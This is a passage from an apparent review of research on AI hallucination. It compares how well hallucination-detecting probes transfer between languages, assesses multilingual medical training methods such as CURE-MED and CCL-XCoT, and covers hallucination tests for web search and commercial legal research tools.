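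Even with a stable AUROC, a detector also lets through more false answers where errors are more common. At the average accuracies on questions about capitals, if a detector flagged 70% of false answers and 30% of true ones, about 11% of the answers it left unflagged would be false in English and 52% in Bengali.

### Probes trained only on English

Every probe so far was trained and tested in the same language. A developer would rather train one probe on English, where labelled answers are easiest to get, and use it for every language. Datta and colleagues also tried this. These are the average AUROCs of the attention-based probes on capitals.

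| Training answers | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| English only | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| All five languages together | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |

When trained only on English, the probes performed close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Across the three factual sets and four languages, their AUROC was 20 to 38% lower than in English. German was affected too, although it is a high-resource language and shares its alphabet with English.

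Datta and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified example in which a probe uses a single number. In English, false answers have values around −5 and true ones around 5, so a cut-off at zero separates them almost perfectly. In Urdu, false answers have values around 10 and true ones around −10. The model's activity still distinguishes true from false at the same cut-off, but the English probe would mislabel nearly every Urdu answer because the two sides are reversed. Something slightly like this may have happened with Mistral 7B, whose English-trained probe scored 41 on Urdu capitals, below the 50 expected from guessing.

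English-trained probes came much closer to matching probes trained in the target language on the multiple-choice questions than on the factual sets. On Bengali science questions, they scored 62, against 64 for the Bengali-trained probes. Across both subjects they scored 2 to 7 points lower, compared with 12 to 34 points lower on the factual sets. One possible reason is that the probe reads the first token of the answer. In the multiple-choice test, the models had to begin with A, B, C or D in every language, while an answer about a capital begins with part of a name, often in another script. The Bengali-trained probes also scored low themselves, which left less room for a gap.

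Training on all the languages together removed most of the loss. But the training data included the target language, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on those five languages would work in a new language such as Kazakh. The result may also slightly overstate how well the pooled probes work. If the researchers split each language's questions at random, the training data could contain the Bengali version of a question whose Hindi version was in the test set. The probe could then have learned that the models tend to get that question wrong.

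### From English to Arabic and back

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about moving probes between languages. They had GPT-4o translate TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into Arabic, then corrected the translations by hand and kept 772 of the 817 questions. Six open models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters answered in both languages, and GPT-4o labelled the answers.

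For these probes, Alansari and colleagues took every second layer and measured how much the model's internal numbers had changed from one to the next, instead of using the raw numbers. They did the same for the model's attention patterns and added summaries of how probable its words were. A small network then learned to predict false answers from these features. The table gives average AUROCs over six training runs. In each pair of columns, both probes were tested on the same questions.

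| Model | Tested in Arabic: trained on Arabic | Trained on English | Tested in English: trained on English | Trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 77.6 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 76.0 | 73.4 | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.6 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 59.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 79.4 | 63.4 | 71.5 | 66.4 |
| ALLaM 7B | 64.7 | 50.7 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| Silma 9B | 78.9 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 43.9 |

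With Phi-4-mini, an English-trained probe worked as well on Arabic answers as an Arabic-trained one, and with Aya it came close. The test had 193 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 4 points and neither difference is clear. ALLaM and Silma are designed for Arabic, yet their English-trained probes did not work on Arabic answers.

Silma's probes did worse than guessing in both directions between English and Arabic, and the choice of features seems to be the reason. With only the features based on changes between layers, the English-trained probe scored 32.4 in Arabic because it ranked answers largely the wrong way round, much as in the imagined Urdu example. With only the attention and word-probability features, it scored 75.3, close to the Arabic-trained probe. A developer could avoid Silma's failure by using only the second set of features, but would need some labelled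 Arabic answers to know which set to choose.

The article overstates its results in several places. It states that moving between languages consistently lowered performance in all the models, but Phi-4-mini's score in Arabic didn't fall. It also presents Aya as transferring well, although Aya's probe lost 26 points when moved from Arabic to English. Finally, it concludes that features based on changes between layers are the most transferable, but between languages, probes using only attention features scored about 5.5 points higher on average than probes using only layer-change features.

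The two languages' features also had different scales, partly because the models gave lower probabilities to Arabic tokens. Alansari and colleagues therefore rescaled the training and test features separately, ranking each feature's values within each language and mapping the ranks onto a standard bell curve. This needs no labels, but it does need a batch of answers in the target language. A hospital would have to collect a reasonable sample of Arabic answers before using such a probe, ideally with a similar mix of questions to those it expected later.

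### A different set of questions in the same language

Alansari and colleagues also changed the questions but kept the language the same. HalluScore is a set of 827 questions written in Arabic, on subjects including science, health, religion and Arab culture. Like TruthfulQA, it contains many questions meant to trick a model into a false answer. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models for each move, next to the average for probes trained on the target set.

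| Trained on | Tested on | After the move | Trained on the target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 62.6 | 74.5 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 58.4 | 71.9 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| English TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| HalluScore | English TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 71.9 |

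On average, changing the questions reduced the probes' performance less than changing the language did. In four of the six models, probes trained on Arabic TruthfulQA beat those trained on HalluScore by 1 to 15 points. Alansari and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA gives a clearer signal to learn from because HalluScore's questions are harder and more ambiguous.

A simpler explanation may be that models gave few true answers on HalluScore. The F1 score combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that the detector flags, so a detector that flags everything scores well when nearly all answers are false. The HalluScore-trained probe for Phi-4-mini had an F1 score of 97.77 in all six runs, the same score it would get by flagging all 206 test answers if 197 of them were false. Its training set would then have contained only about 27 true answers, too few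 to learn much from.

It would also mean that Phi-4-mini's rise in AUROC, from 57.0 to 71.8, depends on how the probes ranked nine true answers. By a standard approximation, each figure has a standard error of about 10 points. Silma and Ministral gained 2.5 and 1.4 points, less than the variation between training runs. So the results suggest that a probe can still work after a modest change of questions, but they can't show that one probe is better than another on HalluScore. Moving between two sets of trick questions is also a much smaller change than moving from general knowledge to medicine.

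### Why the conclusions differ

Datta and colleagues conclude that probes transfer poorly without labelled answers in the target language, while Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals of hallucination transfer across languages for most models. Their results differ less than their conclusions. In Datta's study, English-trained probes scored 12 to 18 points lower on questions about capitals than probes trained in the target language. In Alansari's study, the average loss from English to Arabic was 12 points, with a range of 0 to 36.

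The remaining difference could come from the features. A raw probe weights thousands of specific numbers individually, so it fails if the model uses those numbers differently in another language. The total amount of change between layers doesn't depend on which numbers changed, so it may be more alike across languages. Rescaling each language separately would also correct a simple shift in the values, but not a reversal. Neither study ran both kinds of probe on the same answers, and the two studies used different models and languages.

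Datta and colleagues also propose causes within the models, starting with tokenisation. They found that models were less accurate in languages with more tokens per byte of text. (Bengali characters usually take three bytes and English letters one, so this measure understates the gap per character.) They argue that splitting a word into more and rarer tokens makes the model choose among many unfamiliar options at each step, which leads to errors. By contrast, a probe only has to choose between true and false, whatever the language.

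To support this, they measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. For the first token of answers about capitals, Mistral Small's entropy was 0.33 in English and 1.76 in Urdu. The entropy of the probes' predictions varied much less across languages. This shows that the probes were about equally confident in each language, but they may not have been equally accurate.

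Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the explanation. On official languages, its first-token entropy was 0.74 in English and 0.36 in Hindi, which indicates greater confidence in Hindi, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 44%. Tokenisation may still contribute to errors, but its effect is hard to separate from that of scarce training text, as in the comparison of African languages by Lundin and colleagues.

Alansari and colleagues point instead to alignment, or how similarly a model represents the same content in two languages. They plotted the probes' features in two dimensions and found that the English and Arabic points overlapped more for Phi-4-mini and Aya than for ALLaM and Silma. They attribute the greater overlap to training data that is more balanced between languages. But overlap should help transfer equally in both directions, and Aya's probe transferred well from English to Arabic but badly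 from Arabic to English. Ministral's internal activity changed in nearly the same way from layer to layer in both languages, yet its English-trained probe lost 16 points in Arabic. Six models are too few to show whether alignment explains how well probes transfer.

A model makes different mistakes in each language, which complicates comparisons between languages. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, avoided this by giving two older models the same ready-made true and false answers in every language. Gemini 2.5 Flash had translated the questions and answers from English. Their probe combined information from many layers and used several classifiers together. With Mistral 7B on HaluEval, its AUROC was 98.4 in English, 96.2 in French, 89.1 in Bengali and 78.5 in Amharic, compared with 95.4, 92.1, 78.4 and 62.3 for the best competing detector.

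Since the share of false answers was the same throughout, the decline must come from how the models process each language or from the translations. The decline is larger than most of those Datta and colleagues found on factual questions, and Amharic has less text available than any of the languages they tested. Alvi and colleagues describe the result as successful transfer, but they don't make clear whether the probe was trained only on English answers.

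The very high English scores may also overstate how well the probe detects falsehood. In the other test set, the true answers came from the TriviaQA dataset and a small model wrote the false ones, so a probe could learn to tell the two writing styles apart instead. That difference in style would be absent when a model judges its own answers.

### What a medical test would need

None of these experiments measured how well a probe trained on English medical answers works on medical answers in another language. Health was one of many subjects in TruthfulQA and HalluScore, and the results don't list it separately. Probes could work better on medicine than on general knowledge if models have clearer signs of uncertainty about rare diseases, or worse if models are confidently wrong about outdated treatments.

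The existing multilingual medical exams are too small for this purpose. Yeginbergen and colleagues had 125 questions in each of six languages, so a test on a fifth of them would use only 25 per language. The translated collection that Datta and colleagues used for science and humanities also has clinical medicine questions, which would be a practical starting point. Ideally, the test would include free-text answers that clinicians had labelled in each language. It would compare an English-trained probe with one trained in the target language, and report how many false answers each one missed at a fixed threshold.

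## Training models for medicine in many languages

A detector can warn a Bengali speaker about a false answer, but it can't supply a better one. Further training might improve the answers, because it changes the model itself. But most tests of multilingual medical training have measured exam scores, which can rise without a model's longer answers becoming more truthful.

### More medical text in more languages

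In *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 25.5 billion tokens of medical text in English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian and Spanish. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict this text word by word, then trained it on about 45,000 exam questions. The resulting model, MMed-Llama 3, scored 67.8% on other questions from the same exams, compared with 62.8% for Llama 3 after the exam training alone.

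Japanese accounted for almost half of the average gain. Its score rose by 13.6 points, while scores in the other languages rose by 1.0 to 4.8. The Japanese scores are consistent with a test of only 199 questions. The model's explanations barely changed, with their word overlap with reference explanations going from 46.8 to 47.2. This overlap is most of the evidence on their quality, but a false explanation can share many words with a true one.

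The exam gains also did not appear in a later test with open-ended questions. In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked medical questions in 13 languages. MMed-Llama 3 answered 28.1% correctly and Llama 3 answered 28.9%. MMed-Llama 3's medical training text covered only three of the 13 languages, so the lack of improvement could be due to the new languages, the new format, or both.

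A larger project has since surpassed MMed-Llama 3. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 800,000 medical entries in 20 languages, mostly by machine translation, and trained small models on 12 of those languages. Average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2% for Qwen3 4B and from 42.0% to 57.3% for MedGemma 4B. Gains were especially large in low-resource languages such as Wolof and Zulu. The best commercial model in the same test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.3%. The training and test questions came from the same collection, and the trained models were tested only on questions with fixed answers.

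Medical training that isn't designed for many languages has less predictable effects. Yang and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were built on. MedGemma 27B scored 6 points higher than Gemma 3 27B, but several other medical models scored lower than their general versions.

*HealMed* (2026) compared models' scores in six higher-resource languages and three lower-resource ones (Thai, Swahili and Zulu), using translations corrected by medical experts. The gap between the two groups was 9.7 points for Gemma 3 27B and at least 13.6 for MedGemma, so MedGemma's medical training seems to have helped less in the lower-resource languages. Another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1 72B, had a smaller gap than its general counterpart (at most 20.8 points, compared with 26.8). Five commercial general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points.

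### How CURE-MED trains a model

CURE-MED aims to make answers correct and in the same language as the question. Its benchmark has 15,774 questions in 13 languages other than English. GPT-4o drafted multiple-choice questions from MedlinePlus, a US government health website, writing each language version separately instead of translating. Onyame and colleagues removed questions that three small models all got right, then had GPT-4o turn the rest into open-ended questions with a single correct answer. Medical professionals and native speakers reviewed the results.

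The training has two stages. In the first, models from the Qwen2.5 family learn to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o wrote in a mixture of English and the question's language. The final answer is always in the question's language. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 16 responses to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is

R = 0.65 × correctness + 0.30 × language + 0.05 × format

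GPT-4.1 rates correctness from 0 to 1. The language score is 1 if the response is in the right language and 0 otherwise, and the format score works the same way. For a question in Hausa, a correct answer in Hausa scores 1.00 overall, a correct answer in English 0.70, and a wrong answer in Hausa 0.35, if all three follow the format.

Reinforcement learning begins with the languages in which Qwen2.5 14B was most accurate and adds harder ones later, while continuing to use earlier material. Because accuracy sets the order, Hindi is in the lowest tier and Bengali in the middle one, although the article describes the tiers as levels of resources. The 7-billion-parameter model had reached 50.0% accuracy after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 54.4% in the usual order but lowered it to 36.6% in the reverse order.

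### Right answers in the right language

The next table gives average results for the 7-billion-parameter model before and after CURE-MED training. The last two columns show how often the final answer was in the question's language.

| Languages | Correct, before | Correct, after | Right language, before | Right language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Japanese, Spanish, Vietnamese | 66.5% | 74.5% | 63.6% | 95.3% |
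| Korean, Thai, Turkish, Bengali | 28.7% | 53.7% | 17.5% | 84.5% |
| Amharic, Yoruba, Hausa, Hindi, Swahili | 2.1% | 37.1% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The lowest tier gained 35 points and the highest 8. Training also removed a larger share of the errors in the lowest tier (36%, compared with 24% in the highest), but the two tiers remained 37 points apart. Scores also varied within each tier. Hindi reached 48.5% correct, for example, and Amharic 17.1%. The percentages are consistent with tests of about 75 to 140 questions per language, so a small gain such as Vietnamese's 3.8 points could be due to chance.

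Most of the improvement came from training the model to imitate the mixed-language reasoning. That stage raised overall accuracy from 29.6% to 50.0% and the share of answers in the right language from 25.4% to 83.5%. Reinforcement learning then added 4.3 points to accuracy and 1.8 points to the share of answers in the right language. More conventional training on multilingual reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, at 30.1%.

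Even stronger models can answer correctly but in the wrong language. GPT-5-mini answered 89.9% of the Hausa questions correctly, but only 43.0% of its answers were in Hausa. A Hausa speaker who can't read English would get little from the rest. *HealMed* tested ten models on longer answers and found that 17.0% of the Swahili answers and 30.9% of the Zulu ones were in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. Problems with medical terms were more common, affecting half of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones.

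The largest CURE-MED model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 70.0% accuracy and gave 95.0% of its answers in the right language. Among the commercial models, it beat only the two Gemini models on accuracy, though Onyame and colleagues describe it as outperforming several. Claude 3 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, scored 73.3% and used the right language 93.4% of the time without CURE-MED training.

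The Gemini results are probably unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.6% overall and 23.6% in French, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a lack of medical knowledge. Yang and colleagues had found the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash the most accurate of 56 models.

CURE-MED's reported gains may also be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o wrote the questions and example reasoning used in training and graded the test, so it may have favoured answers resembling its own. If the researchers split the questions into training and test sets at random, the training data could also have included a French version of a Yoruba test question.

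### Correct diagnoses with invented symptoms

A correct final answer can follow from false reasoning, as in one of CURE-MED's published training examples. The question, in French, describes a 34-year-old woman with a history of gallstones who has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, nausea and vomiting. The reasoning reaches the correct diagnosis, acute inflammation of the gallbladder, but it cites a fever of 38.5°C and tenderness on examination, neither of which is in the question.

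Human reviewers checked such examples for a correct final answer, the right language and the required format. A model could therefore learn to invent findings that support its diagnosis. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 also checks whether the reasoning is clinically sound, which might discourage this. But the accuracy figures measure only the final answer, so they don't show whether invented symptoms became more or less common.

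The reward also gives the model little incentive to say it doesn't know. "I don't know" in Hausa would presumably earn 0.35, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right would earn 0.415 on average. The training therefore creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described for tests in general.

To tie the reasoning to a source, Ferrazzi and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B medical passages from Wikipedia along with each question and its correct answer, and had it write 500,000 explanations in English, Italian and Spanish. Training two models with 8 billion parameters on these explanations raised exam accuracy by 3.3 points on average. For both models, placing two explanations of similar questions in the prompt instead worked better. Llama 3 8B gained 6.2 points that way and 4.0 from training. A hospital might therefore get more from a good collection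 of worked examples than from retraining its model, at least on exam questions.

### CCL-XCoT: linking languages inside the model

Zheng and colleagues tested a method called CCL-XCoT on questions about Singaporean culture. Their test provides more direct evidence about false statements, because experts checked each answer for factual errors. But the questions weren't medical, so the test doesn't show how well the method works in medicine.

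The full method adds a step before the English-first reasoning described earlier. This step, contrastive training, makes the model's internal representation of a sentence more like that of its translation and less like those of other sentences. For a batch of T sentence pairs, training reduces

L = −(1/T) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(bᵢ, aᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(bᵢ, aⱼ)/τ) ) ]

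Here aᵢ is an English sentence, bᵢ is its translation, s measures the similarity of their representations, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates close matches from distant ones. In a batch of two pairs with τ = 1, if an English sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to its own translation and 0.2 to the other, the first fraction is 0.65 and adds 0.44 to the sum inside the average. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and −0.1, the fraction rises to 0.73 and adds 0.31.

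Zheng and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 sentence pairs for each of Chinese, Malay and Tamil, then on 10,000 paragraph pairs. They continued ordinary next-word training at the same time so that the model would not lose its general abilities. They did the English-first training last, with the cultural facts only in English. The table shows the share of complete and error-free answers.

| Model and training | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
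|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts in English | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| With English-first reasoning | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| With sentence pairs as well | 69% | 59% | 51% |
| With paragraph pairs as well | 74% | 63% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 42% | 50% | 24% |

In English, the fully trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 94% and the 70-billion-parameter model 85%. The larger model's score was therefore 61 points lower in Tamil than in English, and the smaller model's was 39 points lower. But the smaller model had been trained on 10,000 questions and answers about Singaporean culture, while the larger one was apparently the standard release, so the comparison can't establish that CCL-XCoT makes up for a model's size. The first four rows are better evidence, because the model had the same English facts in all four.

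Some of the improvement came from fuller answers, since the experts also rejected answers that were accurate but incomplete. The error types suggest that false statements became rarer too. Before the extra training, more than 90% of the faulty Tamil answers had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, the faults in Chinese and Malay were mostly wrong details, such as years or road names. Zheng and colleagues say that their method does little against such errors, which remained common even in high-resource languages. In medicine, a similar error, such as a wrong dose, would be dangerous.

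Reasoning entirely in English may not be best. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) combined reasoning in English and the local language on medical questions, and found the local-language reasoning especially useful in low-resource languages.

### What gets lost in translated records

A cheaper way to obtain training data is to translate it from English. In *When Multilingual Models Compete with Monolingual Domain-Specific Models in Clinical Question Answering*, Lanz and Pecina (2025) translated English hospital records into Bulgarian, Czech, Greek, Spanish, Polish and Romanian. Their models had to find the passage in a record that answers a question, such as whether the patient has ever taken heparin. Such a model can point to the wrong passage but can't write a false statement of its own.

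The translation software sometimes hallucinated, especially when a record was full of abbreviations and numbers. Adding the sentence "Based on medical reports." to each piece of text before translation, and removing it afterwards, reduced the problem.

The answer passages were harder to preserve. Each English question came with the exact position of its answer, and Lanz and Pecina had to find the matching words in the translation. To check the match, they mapped each passage into the translation and back. For questions about medication, the best software for each language recovered the exact original passage 73% of the time in Spanish and 42% in Greek. The test is strict, because a passage may be mapped correctly into the translation and fail only on the way back. But training on a misplaced passage teaches the model a wrong answer, and a misplaced passage in the test data can make a correct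 answer look wrong.

Discarding the worst 15% of the matches improved the models, but discarding more began to remove useful difficult examples. Training on all seven languages together also helped a little. For mBERT, a multilingual model, it raised word overlap with the correct medication passages by 1.4 points in English and 2.6 to 3.6 points in the other languages.

General multilingual training was useful even in English. mBERT scored 75.3 on the medication questions when trained only on English data, while two English models with biomedical or clinical training scored 74.4 and 73.9. When trained only on the translated records, mBERT scored 75.9 in English, although it found the exact passage slightly less often. The translations evidently kept much of what the model needed to learn.

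### Languages absent from training

Onyame and colleagues tested CURE-MED on existing medical exams, including some in languages outside its 13. These are the accuracies before and after training.

| Exam language | 7B, before | 7B, after | 32B, before | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 53.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Italian | 34.4% | 47.2% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Simplified Chinese | 73.0% | 70.0% | 84.0% | 81.0% |
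| Traditional Chinese | 60.0% | 57.0% | 71.0% | 76.0% |

Scores rose clearly in Russian and Italian, but mostly not in Chinese. The smallest model made far larger gains, but these are hard to interpret. On one exam in English, its score rose from 1.4% to 44.8%. Random guessing would score at least 20%, so before training the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. All the new languages have plenty of text available. Whether training in Swahili would help with Zulu, a related language, remains untested.

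Results on real hospital records are much less favourable. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (Lanz, 2026) used about 1,600 records of stroke patients from several countries, in which clinicians had marked the passages that answer each question. The table shows how well one model, mmBERT, found those passages, measured by word overlap. The last row gives the share of questions in the whole collection that have no answer passage in the record.

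| Training records | Bulgarian | Greek | English | Polish | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested language only | 90.5 | 90.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| All five languages | 87.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| The other four languages only | 66.8 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 63.4 |
| Questions with no passage | 65.8% | 52.3% | 63.8% | 68.7% | 63.6% |

When a question has no passage, a model scores 100 for reporting that there is none. A model that always gave that answer would therefore score close to the values in the last row. The models trained only on other languages scored barely higher, so they must have found very few of the passages that existed.

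The best models had trained only on the tested language. Adding translated records didn't improve them and generally made them worse. Translated records did help when records in the tested language were scarce. Lanz attributes the differences between languages mainly to how hospitals write their records, and an English record translated into Polish still doesn't look like one from a Polish hospital.

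The second half of the task, filling in the registry form, transferred better between languages. Given the correct passages, the best language model did this with 95% accuracy after training on the tested language and 89% after training only on the other languages. A hospital adding a new language would therefore mainly need local records with the relevant passages marked.

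## The same remedies in law, finance and other fields

In a recent test, giving models web search sharply reduced their unsupported claims about medical guidelines, but reduced those about law much less. The test, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), asked the same models English questions from four fields, with and without search. Few studies compare medicine with other fields so directly. Much of the work on hallucination in law and finance includes no medical questions, so it can show how well a method works in those fields, but not whether it works less well there than in medicine.

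### Web search in four fields

The 950 opening questions covered medical guidelines, academic research, law and programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines and the research questions from paper abstracts. One legal question was whether a court should hear a witness who says that, the night before an alleged assault, the accused talked about leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Another model then added two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers.

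Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge, also built on GPT-5-mini, picked out the claims, looked up the cited sources and read their full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support the claim. Answers about programming rarely cite sources, so for those the judge looked for code that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. One such fault counted against the whole answer, so the programming rates are hard to compare with the others.

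The table gives the hallucination rates for the two newest models that Fan and colleagues tested with search, both from late 2025.

| Model | Medical guidelines | Research | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% |

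A true medical statement counts as a hallucination here if the cited guideline supports only part of it. The judge's instructions are also strict about citations, so a wrong year can be enough. The high medical rates therefore don't mean that most of the medical statements were false.

Search reduced hallucinations on medical questions by 34% for GPT-5.2 and 66% for Claude, and by nearly as much on research questions (30% and 65%). In law, Claude's rate fell by 26% with search, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly. In programming, GPT-5.2's rate halved and Claude's rose slightly. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's legal hallucination rate without search also varied irregularly with the amount of reasoning, rising from 28.8% at the low setting to 33.5% at medium, then falling to 25.7% at high.

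Law had less room for improvement, which may explain most of Claude's smaller improvement there. With search, Claude's hallucination rate ended up close to 30% in every field, perhaps because search could not remove some errors. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.2, whose rates in law and programming started at almost the same level and then diverged.

The kind of knowledge a question requires may matter more than its field. Many legal questions depend on famous cases and rules that appear widely online, so a model can often cite them correctly from memory. The exact wording of a clinical guideline appears less often. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found no clear differences between arts, geography, history, research and science. Models tended to guess when a question concerned an obscure but real painting or paper, and to decline to answer when the item was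 invented. The test did not cover medicine or law, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

Search helped models find real sources more than it helped them represent those sources correctly. On research questions, the share of claims with a missing or miscited source fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. The share of claims that their source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Claude cited encyclopaedic pages more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers, so some of Claude's larger gain may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

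### Reasoning, self-review and the choice of model

Fan and colleagues also ran three models with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The next table shows how many percentage points reasoning changed the hallucination rate by when the models did not use search.

| Model | Medical guidelines | Research | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −9.0 | −3.8 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
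| GPT-5.2 | +1.3 | −4.1 | −12.9 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.7 | +6.8 |

With GPT-5, reasoning helped more in medicine than in law. With GPT-5.2, released four months later, it helped a great deal in law and not at all in medicine. Because the pattern reversed between the two models, a difference between fields in one model is weak evidence about the fields themselves.

In medicine, law and research, later answers in a conversation contained more hallucinations than earlier ones, partly because models repeated their own false references. In programming the rate fell, because follow-up questions tended to narrow the task to a particular function or error. A remedy that works on single medical questions may therefore work less well in a long legal consultation than in a long programming session.

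The earlier comparison of self-review across fields is harder to interpret. *The Dawn After the Dark* used expert-written questions for biomedicine and science, but took its finance and education questions mainly from everyday conversation and open websites. Self-review could help one group more than the other because of how people phrased the questions.

Switching to a more reliable model is perhaps the simplest remedy, but the best model for health questions may not be the best for legal ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong guesses. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes it as having 6,000 questions in six fields: health, law, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The leading models in these fields came from three different laboratories. The benchmark compares medicine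 directly with other fields, but it tests different models rather than different methods applied to the same model.

### Retrieval in commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers have advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims on three commercial products in spring 2024, using no medical questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large databases of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by its publisher's lawyers.

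The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions that the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer. Another grader, who hadn't seen their grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

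The grading separates a wrong answer from a citation that doesn't support the claim. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

- "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate, because that is the case that established the right.
- "No" is incorrect, whatever it cites.
- "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, is "misgrounded". The answer is right, but the case is about police questioning.
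- "Yes" without any citation is incomplete. It contains nothing false, but gives a lawyer nothing to rely on.

Magesh and colleagues count incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

Real errors were often harder to spot. One answer from Lexis+ AI stated that Missouri law makes sleeping on state-owned land without permission a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real, but in it the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. A lawyer who checked that the case existed, and even found the passage describing the law, could still repeat the mistake in court.

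These were the overall results.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, partly because they answered fewer questions. When Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did give a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each of the other two. The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't show how much retrieval itself helped, because the products may use different models and instructions, and the researchers could not switch retrieval off.

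Westlaw's 33% is a share of whole answers, so it isn't directly comparable to Claude's identical legal rate with search in *HalluHard*, which is a share of individual claims. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include at least one error.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the lists of retrieved documents and judged that poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more, since Westlaw's model often misread relevant documents. The medical experts who examined the passages retrieved for GPT-4o also found both problems, so neither is unique to law.

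These products have changed since 2024. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to describe older versions. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that lawyers had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Errors therefore still reach courts, though one brief is not enough to tell how common they are.

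### Detectors outside their training questions

A detector trained on general questions can work well on medical ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label the training answers by looking up each detail on the web. They tested the probes on new general questions, medical questions from HealthBench, and mathematics problems.

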